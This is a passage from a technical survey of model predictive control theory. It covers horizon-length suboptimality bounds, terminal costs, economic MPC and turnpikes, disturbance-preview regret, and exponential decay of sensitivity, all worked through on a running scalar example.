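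A controller can also estimate α as it runs, since V_N(x) is the minimum its optimiser has just found. *Practical NMPC suboptimality estimates along trajectories* (Grüne and Pannek, 2008) gives two ways to do this. The sharper estimate compares the minima at successive steps, so it is available one step late. The other uses almost only data from the current plan and is more cautious. Grüne and Pannek expect both to be less pessimistic than a guarantee for all states, because they cover only the states the system visits. They suggest using the estimates to lengthen or shorten the window during operation.

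### A sufficient horizon from a single constant

To choose a horizon in advance, one needs α before the controller has run. The usual route is a cost-controllability constant γ such that, for every state and every window length k,

V_k(x) ≤ γ × (the smallest possible cost of one step from x).

In the example, the minimum stage cost is x², so the smallest valid γ is 4.236. One can also find a valid γ without solving the control problem. The action u = −2x brings the state to zero in one step at a total cost of 5x², so γ = 5 is also valid.

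Grüne gives a short argument for why such a constant is enough. Write c₀, c₁, …, c_{N−1} for the costs of the successive steps in the optimal plan from x. The part of the plan from any step onwards is optimal for the time that remains, so it costs at most γ times its own first step. The remaining cost therefore shrinks by a factor of at least (γ − 1)/γ per step, and in a long plan the last step must be cheap compared with the first. After applying its first action, the controller could follow the old plan up to the last step and continue from there for two steps at a cost of at most γc_{N−1}. The new plan is at least as good as that, so

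V_N(x⁺) ≤ V_N(x) − c₀ + (γ − 1)c_{N−1}.

The last term is what the moving window can add, and it fades exponentially as N grows.

Grüne, Pannek and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of Unconstrained Nonlinear MPC Schemes with Time Varying Control Horizon*, get more out of the same idea. They treat the step costs and V_N(x⁺) as unknown numbers and write down the inequalities that come from following the old plan for any number of steps before replanning. A linear program then gives a lower bound on α. For a constant γ the result is

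α = 1 − (γ − 1)^N / (γ^(N−1) − (γ − 1)^(N−1)),

which is positive when

N > 2 + ln(γ − 1) / (ln γ − ln(γ − 1)).

With γ = 4.236 the right-hand side is 6.36, so the formula certifies only horizons of 7 or more, although a horizon of 3 is enough. At N = 7, α is only 0.197, which guarantees an objective value of at most 5.1 times the optimum, while the actual value exceeds the optimum by about five parts in a billion.

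The next table shows the horizon needed to guarantee a given accuracy in this example. The first row comes from an earlier paper by Grüne and Rantzer, *Suboptimality estimates for receding horizon controllers*, which uses the same action u = −2x as above.

| Method | Within 50% of the optimum | Within 10% | Within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bound, from u = −2x | 21 | 27 | 37 |
| Later formula, γ = 5 | 13 | 19 | 28 |
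| Later formula, γ = 4.236 | 10 | 15 | 23 |
| Actual performance | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The 2007 article lists 12, 16 and 23 for the original bound, but the control sequence it gives as their basis makes this system's state grow.

The bounds are conservative because they must hold for every system with the same constant, including nonlinear ones that behave much worse than this one. A horizon that fails the test may still work well, and *Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints* points out that this happens even in linear systems.

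The method is more useful where no exact solution exists. Schurig, Ohlin and colleagues (2026), in *Model Predictive Control for Constrained Linear Positive Systems on Graphs*, route goods through a network of five stores with limited capacity to a single destination. To find γ, they calculate the cost of a simple rule under which each store always sends a fixed share of its contents along one route. The best such rule gives γ = 6.4. The formula then requires N = 12 for stability, and N = 16 gives α = 0.54, which means a cost of at most 1.85 times the optimum. In a simulation that began with every store full, the cost was 56.5 for MPC with N = 16 and 112 for the simple rule. MPC did better partly because it sent some goods around a bottleneck during the first two steps. Schurig and colleagues call the horizon bound conservative.

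For large γ, the certified horizon grows like γ ln γ. Grüne, Pannek and colleagues find that it grows only in proportion to γ if the controller carries out half of each plan before replanning. For γ = 100, this shortens it from 460 to 138. But a better guarantee does not always mean better control. In the example with N = 3, carrying out two actions from each plan raises the actual cost from 4.33x² to 5x². The result matters more for controllers that send their actions over an unreliable network. Grüne and colleagues propose sending the whole plan each time, so the equipment can keep following it if a later message doesn't arrive.

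### Terminal costs and terminal constraints

Without a terminal cost, a longer window has a higher predicted cost, and this is what keeps α below 1. A suitable terminal cost F reverses the effect. The standard condition is that every state in some terminal region around the target allows an action that keeps the state in the region and satisfies

ℓ(x,u) + F(x⁺) ≤ F(x).

From any state in the terminal region, some input must keep the state in the region and lower the terminal cost by at least the cost of that step. If every plan must also end in this region, allowing one more step never raises the optimal predicted cost. Then V_N(x⁺) ≤ V_{N−1}(x⁺) = V_N(x) − ℓ(x,u), where u is the first input of the optimal plan and x⁺ is the state it leads to. This is the relaxed inequality V_N(x⁺) ≤ V_N(x) − αℓ(x,u) with α = 1, and it holds for any horizon at which a plan exists.

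The total cost under MPC is then no higher than the cost predicted in its first plan. It may still not be optimal, because the prediction now includes F and can be well above V∞. Grüne notes that it is generally hard to determine how quickly the gap shrinks as N grows. Grüne and Rantzer show that the loss is at most the largest difference between F and V∞ if the infinite-horizon optimal path is inside the terminal region after N steps.

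In the example, F = cx² meets the condition whenever c is at least 4.236. With c = 10, more than twice the exact value, a one-step window stabilizes the system with a cost 5.1% above the optimum. A two-step window reduces the excess to 0.1%. Setting the terminal cost too high therefore does little harm here, but setting it too low can prevent stabilization. With c = 1 and N = 1, for example, the state never moves. The extreme case of a high terminal cost is a constraint that the plan must end exactly at zero. With N = 1, this forces u = −2x and gives a cost of 5x², 18% above the optimum. With N = 2, the excess is 0.3%.

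Terminal constraints are more restrictive when actions have limits. Suppose u must lie between −1 and 1. From x = 1, the strongest action only holds the state in place, so no controller can return a state of 1 or more to zero. A plan that must end at zero exists only for states up to 0.5 with N = 1, 0.75 with N = 2 and 0.875 with N = 3. For larger states the optimisation has no solution, although a longer sequence of actions may reach zero.

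A larger terminal region extends the range for N = 1. The optimal feedback u = −1.618x respects the limit for states up to 0.618, and using those states as the region, with F = 4.236x², extends the range to 0.809. The gentler feedback u = −1.25x respects the limit up to 0.8. Using this larger region, with the gentler feedback's own cost of 5.857x² as F, extends the range to 0.9. Near the target, the controller with this region and F has a cost 1.1% above the optimum.

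*On Piecewise Quadratic Terminal Costs for MPC* (2026) describes an ideal terminal region and terminal cost. The region lets a short window cover nearly all the states from which the limits can be respected forever, and the cost lies as closely as possible above the infinite-horizon cost. These aims can conflict, because gentler feedback enlarges the region but raises the terminal cost. Li and colleagues argue for favouring the region. They compute the terminal cost as if actions were penalised much more heavily, which makes the feedback gentler. For a system with two states and N = 3, their terminal cost was 2.5 times the usual one. MPC then had a solution from practically every state where any controller could succeed, and its cost was never more than 0.35% above the optimum.

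Designing F and the region still requires some knowledge of a stabilizing controller, which can be hard to obtain for a nonlinear system. *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* avoids this design work by adding M further steps to the window and multiplying their cost by a weight λ. If MPC with horizon M satisfies the relaxed inequality near the target with some α, and λ is at least 1/α, then λV_M meets the terminal-cost condition there. In the example, M = 3 gives λ = 1.083 and a terminal cost of 1.083 × 4x² = 4.333x², just above the required 4.236x².

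The paper's test is a two-state system that ordinary finite-horizon feedback stabilizes only with a horizon of at least 6. The test uses M = 6 after a main window of 10 steps and gives 1/α = 1.31. Raising λ to 10,000 enlarges the set of starting states with guaranteed stability. But the cost is guaranteed only to be at most λ times the optimum, and a bound of 10,000 times the optimum has no practical value.

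### Economic costs and the turnpike property

So far the cost has measured the distance from a chosen target. In economic MPC it measures a quantity such as energy use or output, and the optimisation determines the best steady state. The earlier proofs fail here because the cost may be negative, its infinite sum may not exist, and staying at the best steady state may have a positive cost.

Many such problems have the turnpike property, which means that an optimal plan spends all but a limited number of steps close to the best steady state, however long the window is. The name refers to a toll motorway, which a driver on a long trip joins early and leaves only near the destination.

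Take the same system, x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), but let the cost be u² alone and require the state to stay between −2 and 2. The best steady state is x = 0, where no action is necessary. From x = 2, the optimal plan with N = 10 takes the state through

2, 1.00, 0.51, 0.27, 0.16, 0.12, 0.16, 0.27, 0.51, 1.00, 2.

The plan approaches zero, stays near it, and then lets the state grow to the limit because saving effort at the end has no consequences inside the window. With N = 20, the first and last few states are almost unchanged, and only the middle is longer. MPC never carries out this final growth, just as it never carries out the last hours of the house controllers' plans.

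A condition called strict dissipativity guarantees the turnpike property. It requires a storage function S(x), bounded from below, such that

ℓ(x,u) − ℓ(best steady state) + S(x) − S(x⁺)

is at least some positive amount that grows with the distance from the best steady state. In the example S(x) = −x² works, because u² − x² + (2x + u)² = x² + 2(x + u)², which is at least x². When one adds this up along a plan, all values of S cancel except the first and last. From x = 2, an optimal plan costs at most 12, the infinite-horizon optimum. The squares of its states before the last can therefore add up to at most 12 − 4 + 4 = 12, however long the plan is. Only a limited number of them can be far from zero.

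Without terminal conditions, the departure at the end of the plan still slightly affects the plan's first action. With N = 5, MPC in this example settles at x = 0.187 instead of zero, or at −0.187 if it approaches from the other side, and incurs a cost of 0.035 at every step from then on. Over a thousand steps that adds 35, compared with a total optimal cost of 12 from x = 2. With N = 10 it adds only 0.03.

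Grüne proves a general result of this kind for bounded systems that are strictly dissipative and whose optimal costs vary continuously near the steady state. The cost of T steps of MPC, plus the optimal cost from the state it reaches, exceeds the optimal cost from the initial state by at most T times an error that vanishes as the horizon N grows. The error is multiplied by T because MPC may stop slightly short of the steady state and incur extra cost at every step.

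Terminal conditions can remove this persistent error. In the example, requiring each plan to end at zero is enough. For economic costs in general, however, no systematic way to construct the terminal cost and region is known, according to Grüne's survey, which makes it attractive to use longer windows without terminal conditions.

### Discounted costs in Markov decision processes

Another branch of the theory obtains bounds without any stability condition by discounting later costs. A cost t steps ahead is weighted by δ^t, where the discount factor δ is below 1. In a Markov decision process, the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A rolling-horizon policy is MPC for such a process, with plans that minimise the expected discounted cost over N steps. The policy plans with the true probabilities, so the model is still exact.

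Suppose that each plan ends with a terminal cost that differs from the true optimal cost by at most e in any state. The rolling-horizon policy then costs at most

2δ^N e / (1 − δ)

more than the optimal policy. Every backward step of the recursion shrinks the largest error by a factor of δ, so the policy misjudges the result of each action by at most δ^N e in either direction. It may therefore choose an action that is 2δ^N e worse than the best one. Repeating such a mistake at every step multiplies the loss by 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). Li and colleagues obtain a bound of the same form for linear-quadratic problems. In their tests it was always looser than the bounds that also used the structure of the problem, often by many orders of magnitude.

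A sharper bound is available if there is no terminal cost and every step costs between 0 and C. One more step at the end of the window can raise the predicted cost by at most δ^(N−1) C. The relaxed dynamic programming argument, with this amount as the error, then gives a loss of at most

δ^N C / (1 − δ).

No policy can have a cost above C/(1 − δ), and an N-step window limits the loss to at most δ^N times that amount. Limiting the loss to 1% of that amount takes 44 steps with δ = 0.9 and 459 with δ = 0.99.

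No better bound can hold for all such problems. Suppose a policy must choose irreversibly between paying a tiny amount now and paying nothing for N steps but C at every step after that. A window of N steps contains only the free period, so the policy declines the tiny payment and loses almost exactly δ^N C / (1 − δ). Replanning does not help, because the choice is made before the first charge enters the window.

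## How much each further step of exact forecast is worth

When disturbances act on the system, a short window causes a further loss because the plan leaves out every disturbance beyond the window's end. Yu and colleagues calculated this loss for linear-quadratic problems in which the controller knows A, B, Q and R and has exact forecasts of the next k disturbances. If the controller also uses the exact terminal cost P, the missing disturbances are the only source of loss. In the running example, the first forecast then removes 85% of the gap between ordinary feedback and full-information planning, and each further forecast removes 85% of what is left.

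### The best use of k forecasts

Take one state and one action, and suppose for now that the controller knows every coming disturbance. Without disturbances, the least future cost from state x is Px². Known disturbances add a term in x and a constant, so the least future cost becomes

Px² + 2vx + q.

The number v is positive if the coming disturbances will mostly push the state up, in which case a lower state now is an advantage. Dynamic programming gives both v and the best action.

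1. Write v⁺ for the value of v one step later. The best action minimises Ru² + P(Ax + Bu + w)² + 2v⁺(Ax + Bu + w).
2. Setting the derivative to zero gives u = −Kx − B(Pw + v⁺) / (R + B²P).
3. Putting this action back into the cost and collecting the terms in x gives v = F(Pw + v⁺).
4. Repeating step 3 for later and later disturbances gives v⁺ = P[F w(t+1) + F² w(t+2) + …].

The full-information action is therefore

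u(t) = −Kx(t) − G[w(t) + F w(t+1) + F² w(t+2) + …], with G = BP / (R + B²P).

In the running example, K and G are both 0.618, which gives the formula quoted earlier. If the present action shifts the next state by one unit, optimal feedback reduces that shift to F^j units by the time w(t+j) takes effect, so preparing for a distant disturbance achieves little.

Goel and Hassibi had already derived this rule for a planner that knows all the disturbances in advance. Yu and colleagues extended it to a controller with exact forecasts of k disturbances. Because the cost is quadratic, the best action depends on the disturbances beyond the forecast only through their expected values, given the information the controller has so far. If the disturbances are independent with zero mean, those expected values are all zero and the sum stops after k terms, as it does in MPC. In this case, no policy with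 the same forecasts has a lower expected cost than MPC.

### What each forecast saves

As in the earlier examples, each error in the action adds R + B²P times its square to the regret. With k forecasts, MPC's error is the part of the full-information formula that it leaves out,

G[F^k w(t+k) + F^(k+1) w(t+k+1) + …].

If the disturbances are independent with mean zero and variance σ², the products of different disturbances average to zero and only the squares remain. The average excess per step is then

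gσ² × F^(2k) / (1 − F²), with g = B²P² / (R + B²P).

Ordinary feedback, with k = 0, has an average cost of Pσ². The average cost with look-ahead k is therefore

σ² [P − g(1 + F² + F⁴ + … + F^(2k−2))].

With several states, Yu and colleagues' formula is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of

(P − PHP − PFHF'P − … − PF^(k−1)H(F')^(k−1)P) C,

where C is the covariance matrix of the disturbances and H = B(R + B'PB)⁻¹B'.

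In the running example g = 1, because P² = 1 + P. With unit variance, the first forecast saves 1, the second saves F² = 0.146, the third saves 0.146² = 0.021, and so on.

| Look-ahead k | Average cost per step | Saved by the latest forecast | Ratio to full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.618 | | 3.62 |
| 1 | 0.618 | 1.000 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 0.472 | 0.146 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 0.451 | 0.021 | 1.008 |
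| 4 | 0.448 | 0.003 | 1.001 |
| unlimited | 0.447 | | 1 |

A single shock of +5 after a long quiet period is enough to check these averages, because independent disturbances contribute separately to the average cost. With k = 1 the forecast includes the shock only as it arrives. The controller applies −3.09, which leaves the state at 1.91, and the total cost is 3.09² + 1.618 × 1.91² = 15.5, or 25 times 0.618. With k = 2 the controller can also act one step earlier. It applies −1.18 and then −2.36, which lowers the total cost to 11.8, compared with 11.2 for unlimited warning.

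The savings shrink more slowly when F is closer to 1. If the penalty on acting is a hundred times as large (R = 100), the controller corrects deviations gradually and F rises to 0.905. Each forecast then saves 82% as much as the one before, and the controller needs 24 forecasts instead of 3 to come within 1% of the full-information cost.

Engineers had studied such problems for decades under the name "preview control". The NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Yu and colleagues all wanted more comparison with the wider MPC literature. Liu, Lessard and Seiler (2024), in *Stochastic LQR Design With Disturbance Preview*, connect the problem to preview control and independently derive the same policy and cost. Their examples of sensors that provide forecasts are a laser on a wind turbine that measures the approaching wind and a forward-looking radar that scans the road ahead for a car's active suspension.

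Liu and colleagues also bound the gap to full information from above and below by multiples of the squared size of F^k. The upper bound shows that the gap shrinks at least geometrically. The lower bound is positive only if there are at least as many actions as states, so for many real systems it does not rule out the gap shrinking faster.

### Disturbances that follow a pattern

MPC is no longer optimal when past disturbances carry information about future ones, because it still treats all disturbances beyond the forecast as zero. In an extreme example from Yu and colleagues, the disturbances are either all +1 or all −1, with equal probability, so a forecast of one disturbance reveals all the others.

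On the running plant, the optimal policy with that forecast is u = −0.618x − w. It cancels the disturbance completely, so the state settles at zero and the cost is 1 per step, the same as with full information. MPC with the same forecast applies u = −0.618(x + w), so the state settles 0.618 from the target and the cost is 1.382 per step.

In the long run, the optimal policy does not need the forecast, because observing the first disturbance reveals all the others. Its advantage comes from knowing how the disturbances are related. MPC can gain the same advantage by planning further ahead and using the disturbances' expected values as forecasts for the later steps.

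Without that knowledge, a longer look-ahead quickly makes up the difference. Yu and colleagues prove that MPC's performance ratio, its cost divided by that of the best policy with the same forecasts, approaches 1 exponentially fast as k grows. They assume only that the correlations between disturbances are bounded.

They leave open whether MPC has a constant competitive ratio in linear-quadratic problems, but it does in the running example. With k forecasts, the terms MPC leaves out are F^k times the terms ordinary feedback leaves out k steps later. MPC's regret on any disturbance sequence is therefore at most F^(2k) times ordinary feedback's regret, which is never more than 2.618 times the optimum. The competitive ratio is 1 + 2.618F^(2k), so the last column of the table holds for the worst sequence as well as for random noise.

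### An opponent who chooses the disturbances

Yu and colleagues also consider an opponent who picks each disturbance from a bounded set to maximize the total cost. In their example, the running plant with disturbances between −1 and 1, one forecast is again worth as much as infinitely many.

Let z = x + w, the next state if the controller did nothing. When z is between −1 and 1, the optimal policy is u = −z, which returns the state to zero. When z is larger, the policy leaves 0.382 of the excess over 1 for the next step. If the state starts at zero, it stays there, and each step costs w², which is at most 1. An opponent who sets w = +1 at every step forces an average cost of 1 even on a full-information planner, so further forecasting cannot improve the guarantee.

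Without any forecast, the best guarantee is 2 per step. The policy u = −x achieves it by keeping both the state and the action between −1 and 1. No policy does better, because the opponent can keep the state at least 1 away from zero, and the controller must then apply actions of average size at least 1 to stop the state from drifting further away.

MPC with one forecast can guarantee only 1.382, which is its cost under a steady +1. Two forecasts lower this to 1.056.

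One forecast is as good as infinitely many only when controllers are judged by their largest cost. If the disturbances are instead random and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the policy designed for the opponent costs 0.333 per step, MPC with the same forecast costs 0.206, and full-information planning costs 0.149. No controller with one forecast can do better than 0.206 here, so any such controller has a worst-case regret of at least 0.057 per step. Further forecasts reduce that regret but not the largest cost.

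Liu and Seiler (2026), in *Regret of H∞ Preview Controllers*, find a milder form of this difference in general linear-quadratic systems. As the look-ahead grows, the largest cost per unit of disturbance energy approaches its full-information value, and the optimal worst-case regret approaches zero. They prove both results by showing that even MPC's truncated formula comes arbitrarily close to the full-information cost. The optimal regret is always at least the gap between the largest cost and its full-information value, so it cannot reach zero before that gap closes. In the running example, the gap closes after one forecast, while regret keeps shrinking, to 0.146 of its previous value with each further step.

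### Constant regret from a look-ahead of order log T

The same calculation bounds regret over T steps when the disturbances are bounded, without any assumption about randomness. Let λ be a number below 1 such that the size of F^k is at most a constant times λ^k. With one state, λ can be the absolute value of F. The part of the action that MPC leaves out is then at most a constant times λ^k. Summing its square over T steps bounds the regret by a constant times λ^(2k)T.

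The end of the problem adds a little more. MPC puts the infinite-horizon cost P at the end of every window, even when only a few steps remain and the real final cost is different. This mistake matters only near the end, so it adds at most a constant, however long the run. Yu and colleagues therefore obtain the bound

regret = O(λ^(2k) T + 1),

where O(…) means at most a constant multiple of the expression in brackets. It holds for both random and adversarial disturbances.

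In a 100-step simulation of the Boeing 747 model, Liu and colleagues compared a controller that allowed for the approaching end of the run with one that used the infinite-horizon formula throughout. The two controllers' average costs were similar for about 60 steps, but the one that allowed for the end finished with the lower average.

For a fixed look-ahead, the regret bound grows in proportion to T. To keep it constant, λ^(2k)T must not grow, and setting this product to 1 gives

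k = log T / (2 log(1/λ)).

In the running example, with λ = 0.382, the formula gives 4 forecasts for a thousand steps and 8 for a million. With unit-variance noise, the total expected regret is then about 0.5 over the thousand steps and 0.24 over the million. With hourly steps, eight hours of exact forecasts would be enough to control this plant almost perfectly for a million steps, or about 114 years.

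The general formula can overestimate how many forecasts are needed. With several states, powers of F can grow before they shrink, and Yu and colleagues allow for this by setting λ halfway between 1 and the size of F's largest eigenvalue. In the running example, this gives λ = 0.691 and 19 forecasts instead of 8 for a million steps.

### What the lower bound rules out

Yu and colleagues also prove that for some systems, every controller with k exact forecasts has a regret of at least a constant times the squared size of F^k, multiplied by T − k. In those systems, any algorithm needs a look-ahead of order log T to keep regret constant as T grows, though a better algorithm than MPC might need a fixed number fewer forecasts.

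The proof uses a system with one state and independent zero-mean noise, where MPC is optimal and the cost formula is exact. It works for any such system in which both the state and the action affect the next state, including the running example. The adversarial version follows because, as before, an opponent can do at least as much harm as random noise.

Some problems need fewer than log T forecasts. In the example where all disturbances are equal, the optimal policy has constant regret with one forecast. The lower bound also applies only to total regret, and in the running example three forecasts keep the average cost within 1% of the optimum however long the run.

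### Following a moving target for 200 steps

Yu and colleagues tested MPC on a point that follows a target around a figure of eight. The state is the point's position and velocity in two dimensions, and the action changes the velocity. At every step, noise drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 disturbs each component of the position and velocity. The cost is the squared distance from the target plus the squared action, summed over 200 steps.

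This task fits the linear-quadratic problem if the state is the deviation from the target. The disturbance then includes both the noise and the target's movement. Each disturbance depends on the change from one target position to the next, so knowing the next k positions amounts to having k − 1 disturbance forecasts. MPC in effect assumes that the target stops where the forecast ends. The target actually continues along a regular path, so the theory no longer guarantees that MPC is optimal.

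The regret nevertheless fell exponentially as Yu and colleagues added forecasts. The theory also predicts how fast it should fall. The largest eigenvalues of F have magnitude 0.48 for this system, so each further forecast should eventually reduce the remaining regret to about 23% of its previous value. The test supports the theory when, as the theory assumes, the linear system is known and the forecasts are exact, which here includes forecasts of the random noise.

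### Forecasts of future costs

A year earlier, *Online Optimal Control with Linear Dynamics and Predictions* (Li, Chen and Li, 2019) had reported a similar exponential benefit in a problem without disturbances. In that problem, the cost function changes from step to step, for example because a target moves or an electricity price varies, and the controller knows the cost functions for the current step and the next W − 1 steps. At each step, the controller makes only a few gradient updates instead of solving a new planning problem. Each update adjusts a planned state in the direction that lowers the cost.

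The method describes the whole trajectory of a controllable linear system with a smaller set of planned values that determine all states and actions. Each planned value affects the costs of only a few neighbouring steps. The number of steps affected depends on the controllability index p, which is roughly the number of steps an action needs to influence the whole state. The controller can therefore compute an exact gradient of the total cost over the whole problem from nearby costs alone.

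At each step the controller does the following.

1. Guess the planned value W steps ahead with a simple rule that needs no forecasts, such as the best steady state for the latest known cost.
2. Improve the earlier guesses, working back from the far end of the window, with one gradient update for every p steps.
3. Apply the action that leads to the next planned value, which has by then received K updates, where K is (W − 1)/p rounded down.

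Each update shrinks the regret bound by a constant factor, so the bound falls exponentially with the look-ahead. The factor depends on the condition number ζ, the ratio of the total cost's greatest curvature to its least. It is ((√ζ − 1)/√ζ)² for the faster of two versions that Li and colleagues analyse. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a factor smaller than ((√ζ − 1)/(√ζ + 1))² for all tracking problems with the same ζ and p. This lower bound applies if the look-ahead is at most a third of the run and the target is allowed to move enough.

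With a moving target instead of disturbances, the running plant has ζ = 5 and p = 1. Each further step of look-ahead then multiplies the gradient method's regret guarantee by 0.306 and the lower bound by 0.146. The second factor is exactly F², the factor by which each step multiplies MPC's regret on this plant, so MPC with the exact terminal cost already matches the limit here. The gap between the gradient method's guarantee and the lower bound corresponds to a gap in optimisation theory between the best gradient method Li and colleagues knew of and the theoretical limit for such methods.

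Both bounds for tracking grow with the total distance the target moves rather than with T, so regret stops growing if the target stops moving.

In a simulated tracking task with two states, the regret of the gradient controllers fell exponentially with look-ahead, in stages of two steps because p was 2. Li and colleagues compared them with a version of MPC that stops its optimiser early to save time. With about the same computation, this MPC did much worse. It did better with more iterations, but its regret still levelled off as the window grew. The comparison did not include MPC that solves each planning problem completely.

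Li and colleagues also simulated a two-wheeled robot, which the theory doesn't cover because the robot's dynamics are nonlinear. The robot followed smooth parts of a path well but strayed more in sharp turns. Tracking improved when the look-ahead increased from one second to two.

*Predictive Online Disturbance-Action Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* (Jiang, Li and Xie, 2026) allows both changing costs and random disturbances, but the controller has forecasts only of the costs. A look-ahead and a memory of past disturbances, both of order log T, are enough for the paper's regret guarantee. This guarantee is weaker than Yu and colleagues' because the comparator has no access to future disturbances. The comparator combines a fixed feedback with a weighted sum of past disturbances, and only the weights may change over time. As with static regret, a controller can therefore match its comparator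 and still do much worse than full-information planning.

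## Why the distant future hardly affects the present decision

In the running example, a disturbance j steps ahead enters the optimal action with a weight of 0.618 × 0.382^j. Deriving that formula required quadratic costs and constant dynamics. A weaker property, exponential decay of sensitivity, holds much more widely. It means that changing a disturbance or a target j steps ahead by one unit changes the present optimal action by at most Cλ^j, where λ is below 1 and neither C nor λ depends on the length of the problem. *Perturbation-based Regret Analysis of Predictive Control in Linear Time Varying Systems* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves this without a formula for the optimal action, for linear systems whose dynamics and costs change over time, and uses it to derive guarantees for MPC.

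### Decay in a small matrix

Take five steps of the running example, from a given state x(0) to a given end state x(5) = z. Since u(t) = x(t+1) − x(t) − w(t), the cost of a plan depends only on the four states in between:

x(1)² + … + x(4)² + [x(1) − x(0) − w(0)]² + … + [z − x(4) − w(4)]².

Each of these states appears in its own cost and in two moves, one into it and one out of it. At the optimum, the derivative with respect to every state is zero. Dividing by 2 gives, for t from 1 to 4,

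3x(t) − x(t−1) − x(t+1) = w(t−1) − w(t).

The coefficients form a matrix M, which is half the matrix of second derivatives. Only neighbouring states share a term of the cost, so M is tridiagonal, meaning that its only nonzero entries are on the diagonal and right beside it. If each state is a vector, the entries become small blocks and M is block tridiagonal.

| State | Row of M | Row of M⁻¹, times 55 |
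|---|---|---|
| x(1) | 3, −1, 0, 0 | 21, 8, 3, 1 |
| x(2) | −1, 3, −1, 0 | 8, 24, 9, 3 |
| x(3) | 0, −1, 3, −1 | 3, 9, 24, 8 |
| x(4) | 0, 0, −1, 3 | 1, 3, 8, 21 |

The inverse has no zero entries, so every state in the plan depends on all the data. But the entries shrink by a factor of between 2.6 and 3 with each step away from the diagonal.

The first row of the inverse determines x(1) and therefore the first action. Raising z by one unit adds 1 to the right side of the last equation, which raises the first action by only 1/55. If the state cost is [x(t) − r(t)]², raising the target r(t) by one unit raises the first action by 21/55 for t = 1, 8/55 for t = 2, 3/55 for t = 3 and 1/55 for t = 4. A disturbance appears in two neighbouring equations with opposite signs. One extra unit of disturbance changes the first action by −0.618 for w(0), −0.236 for w(1), −0.091 for w(2), −0.036 for w(3)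 and −0.018 for w(4). With an endless horizon, the last three values would be −0.090, −0.034 and −0.013. They differ because the end state here is fixed.

To see why the inverse shrinks, write M as 3I − S, where I is the identity matrix and S has ones beside the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then

M⁻¹ = (1/3) [I + S/3 + (S/3)² + (S/3)³ + …].

S links each state only to its neighbours, S² links states up to two steps apart, and so on, so the first j terms contribute nothing to an entry j places from the diagonal. S at most doubles a vector's length, so the remaining terms add up to at most (2/3)^j.

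This bound is crude, and Lin and colleagues use a sharper one. If the eigenvalues of a block tridiagonal matrix lie between a and b, both positive, its inverse shrinks at least as fast as the powers of

(√(b/a) − 1) / (√(b/a) + 1).

The eigenvalues of M lie between 1 and 5 for any plan length, so the formula gives (√5 − 1)/(√5 + 1) ≈ 0.382, which is exactly the closed-loop factor F.

The decay depends on the cost of the states. Without that cost, the diagonal entries of M would be 2, and the first row of the inverse would be 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2. The optimal path to a distant end state would then move there in equal steps, starting immediately.

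With costs that are not quadratic, the second derivatives depend on the plan, but the same argument works in small steps.

1. At the optimum, the gradient of the total cost is zero.
2. Change one disturbance slightly. The gradient must stay zero, so the matrix of second derivatives times the rate of change of the plan equals a vector that is nonzero only next to the changed disturbance.
3. Multiply by the inverse matrix. Its entries shrink with distance, and so does the change in the plan.
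4. Add up the small changes on the way from the old data to the new.

Step 4 holds for large changes as well as small ones because Lin and colleagues assume that every cost's curvature stays between two fixed positive limits everywhere.

### Controllability and grouped steps

In the running example, a suitable action can reach any next state, which is why the plan could treat the states as free choices. Most systems do not allow this. Consider a cart with position p and velocity v, whose action changes the velocity:

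p(t+1) = p(t) + v(t), v(t+1) = v(t) + u(t).

No action can change the cart's next position, but two actions are enough to reach any combination of position and velocity. For example, u = 1 followed by u = −1 moves a resting cart by one unit and leaves it at rest. A linear system is controllable if some fixed number of steps is enough to take it from any state to any other. The smallest such number is the controllability index d, which is 2 for the cart.

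The test for controllability uses the controllability matrix,

[A^(d−1)B, …, AB, B].

Multiplying this matrix by the list of the next d actions gives their combined effect on the state after d steps. The actions can produce every state if the rows of the matrix are linearly independent, as the cart's rows, (1, 0) and (1, 1), are. If the dynamics change over time, products of successive A matrices replace the powers of A.

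Lin and colleagues require the smallest singular value of this matrix to stay above a fixed positive number at all times. Without this condition, called uniform controllability, every state could remain reachable, but the effort needed to reach it could grow without limit.

The proof then groups the steps into blocks of length d and treats only the states at times 0, d, 2d and so on as decisions. Controllability allows each of these states to be chosen freely. The system follows the minimum-cost path between consecutive chosen states, and the cost of that path becomes a single term that depends on the two end states and the disturbances between them. Each chosen state therefore shares terms only with the one before and the one after, so the second-derivative matrix is block tridiagonal again. Uniform controllability limits the curvature of the new terms, because a small change at either end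 never requires a very large control effort. The states and actions within a block depend on its two ends in a similarly bounded way, so the decay extends to every step.

Grouping slows the guaranteed decay. When d does not divide the horizon, some groups must have more than d steps, up to 2d − 1. A decay factor of λ₀ per group therefore guarantees a factor of only λ₀^(1/(2d−1)) per step. For the cart, where d = 2, this is the cube root of λ₀.

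The controller in this theory needs exact forecasts of the next k disturbances, costs and dynamics matrices. Lin and colleagues give frequency control in a power grid as one application. The grid's inertia, which resists changes in frequency, varies with the share of renewable power, and operators can forecast it some way ahead.

### From decay to a regret bound

Two planning problems that start from the same state, one over k steps and one over k + 1, share the same data for the first k steps and differ only at the end, so their optimal first actions differ by an amount of order λ^k. Each further step added to the plan changes the first action by less, and the sum of these changes is still of order λ^k. Each MPC action is therefore within order λ^k of the best action from the current state. The influence of the current state on later ones also fades exponentially, so past errors do not accumulate.

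If the disturbances are bounded, Lin and colleagues obtain a regret of O(λ^k T), plus a term of order λ^k for the initial state. A look-ahead of order log T again keeps the total regret bounded. Yu and colleagues' bound for fixed quadratic problems contains λ^(2k), so for the same λ, guaranteeing the same regret under the more general bound takes about twice the look-ahead.

The result holds only above a minimum look-ahead. The error in each action grows with the size of the current state, and each error can enlarge the states that follow. With too short a window this process can run away, as it did with N = 2 in the unstable example. The condition is that k is at least d and that, for some δ between 0 and 1,

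k ≥ 1 + log[C(2C/(1 − λ) + λ) / (1 − δ)] / log(1/λ).

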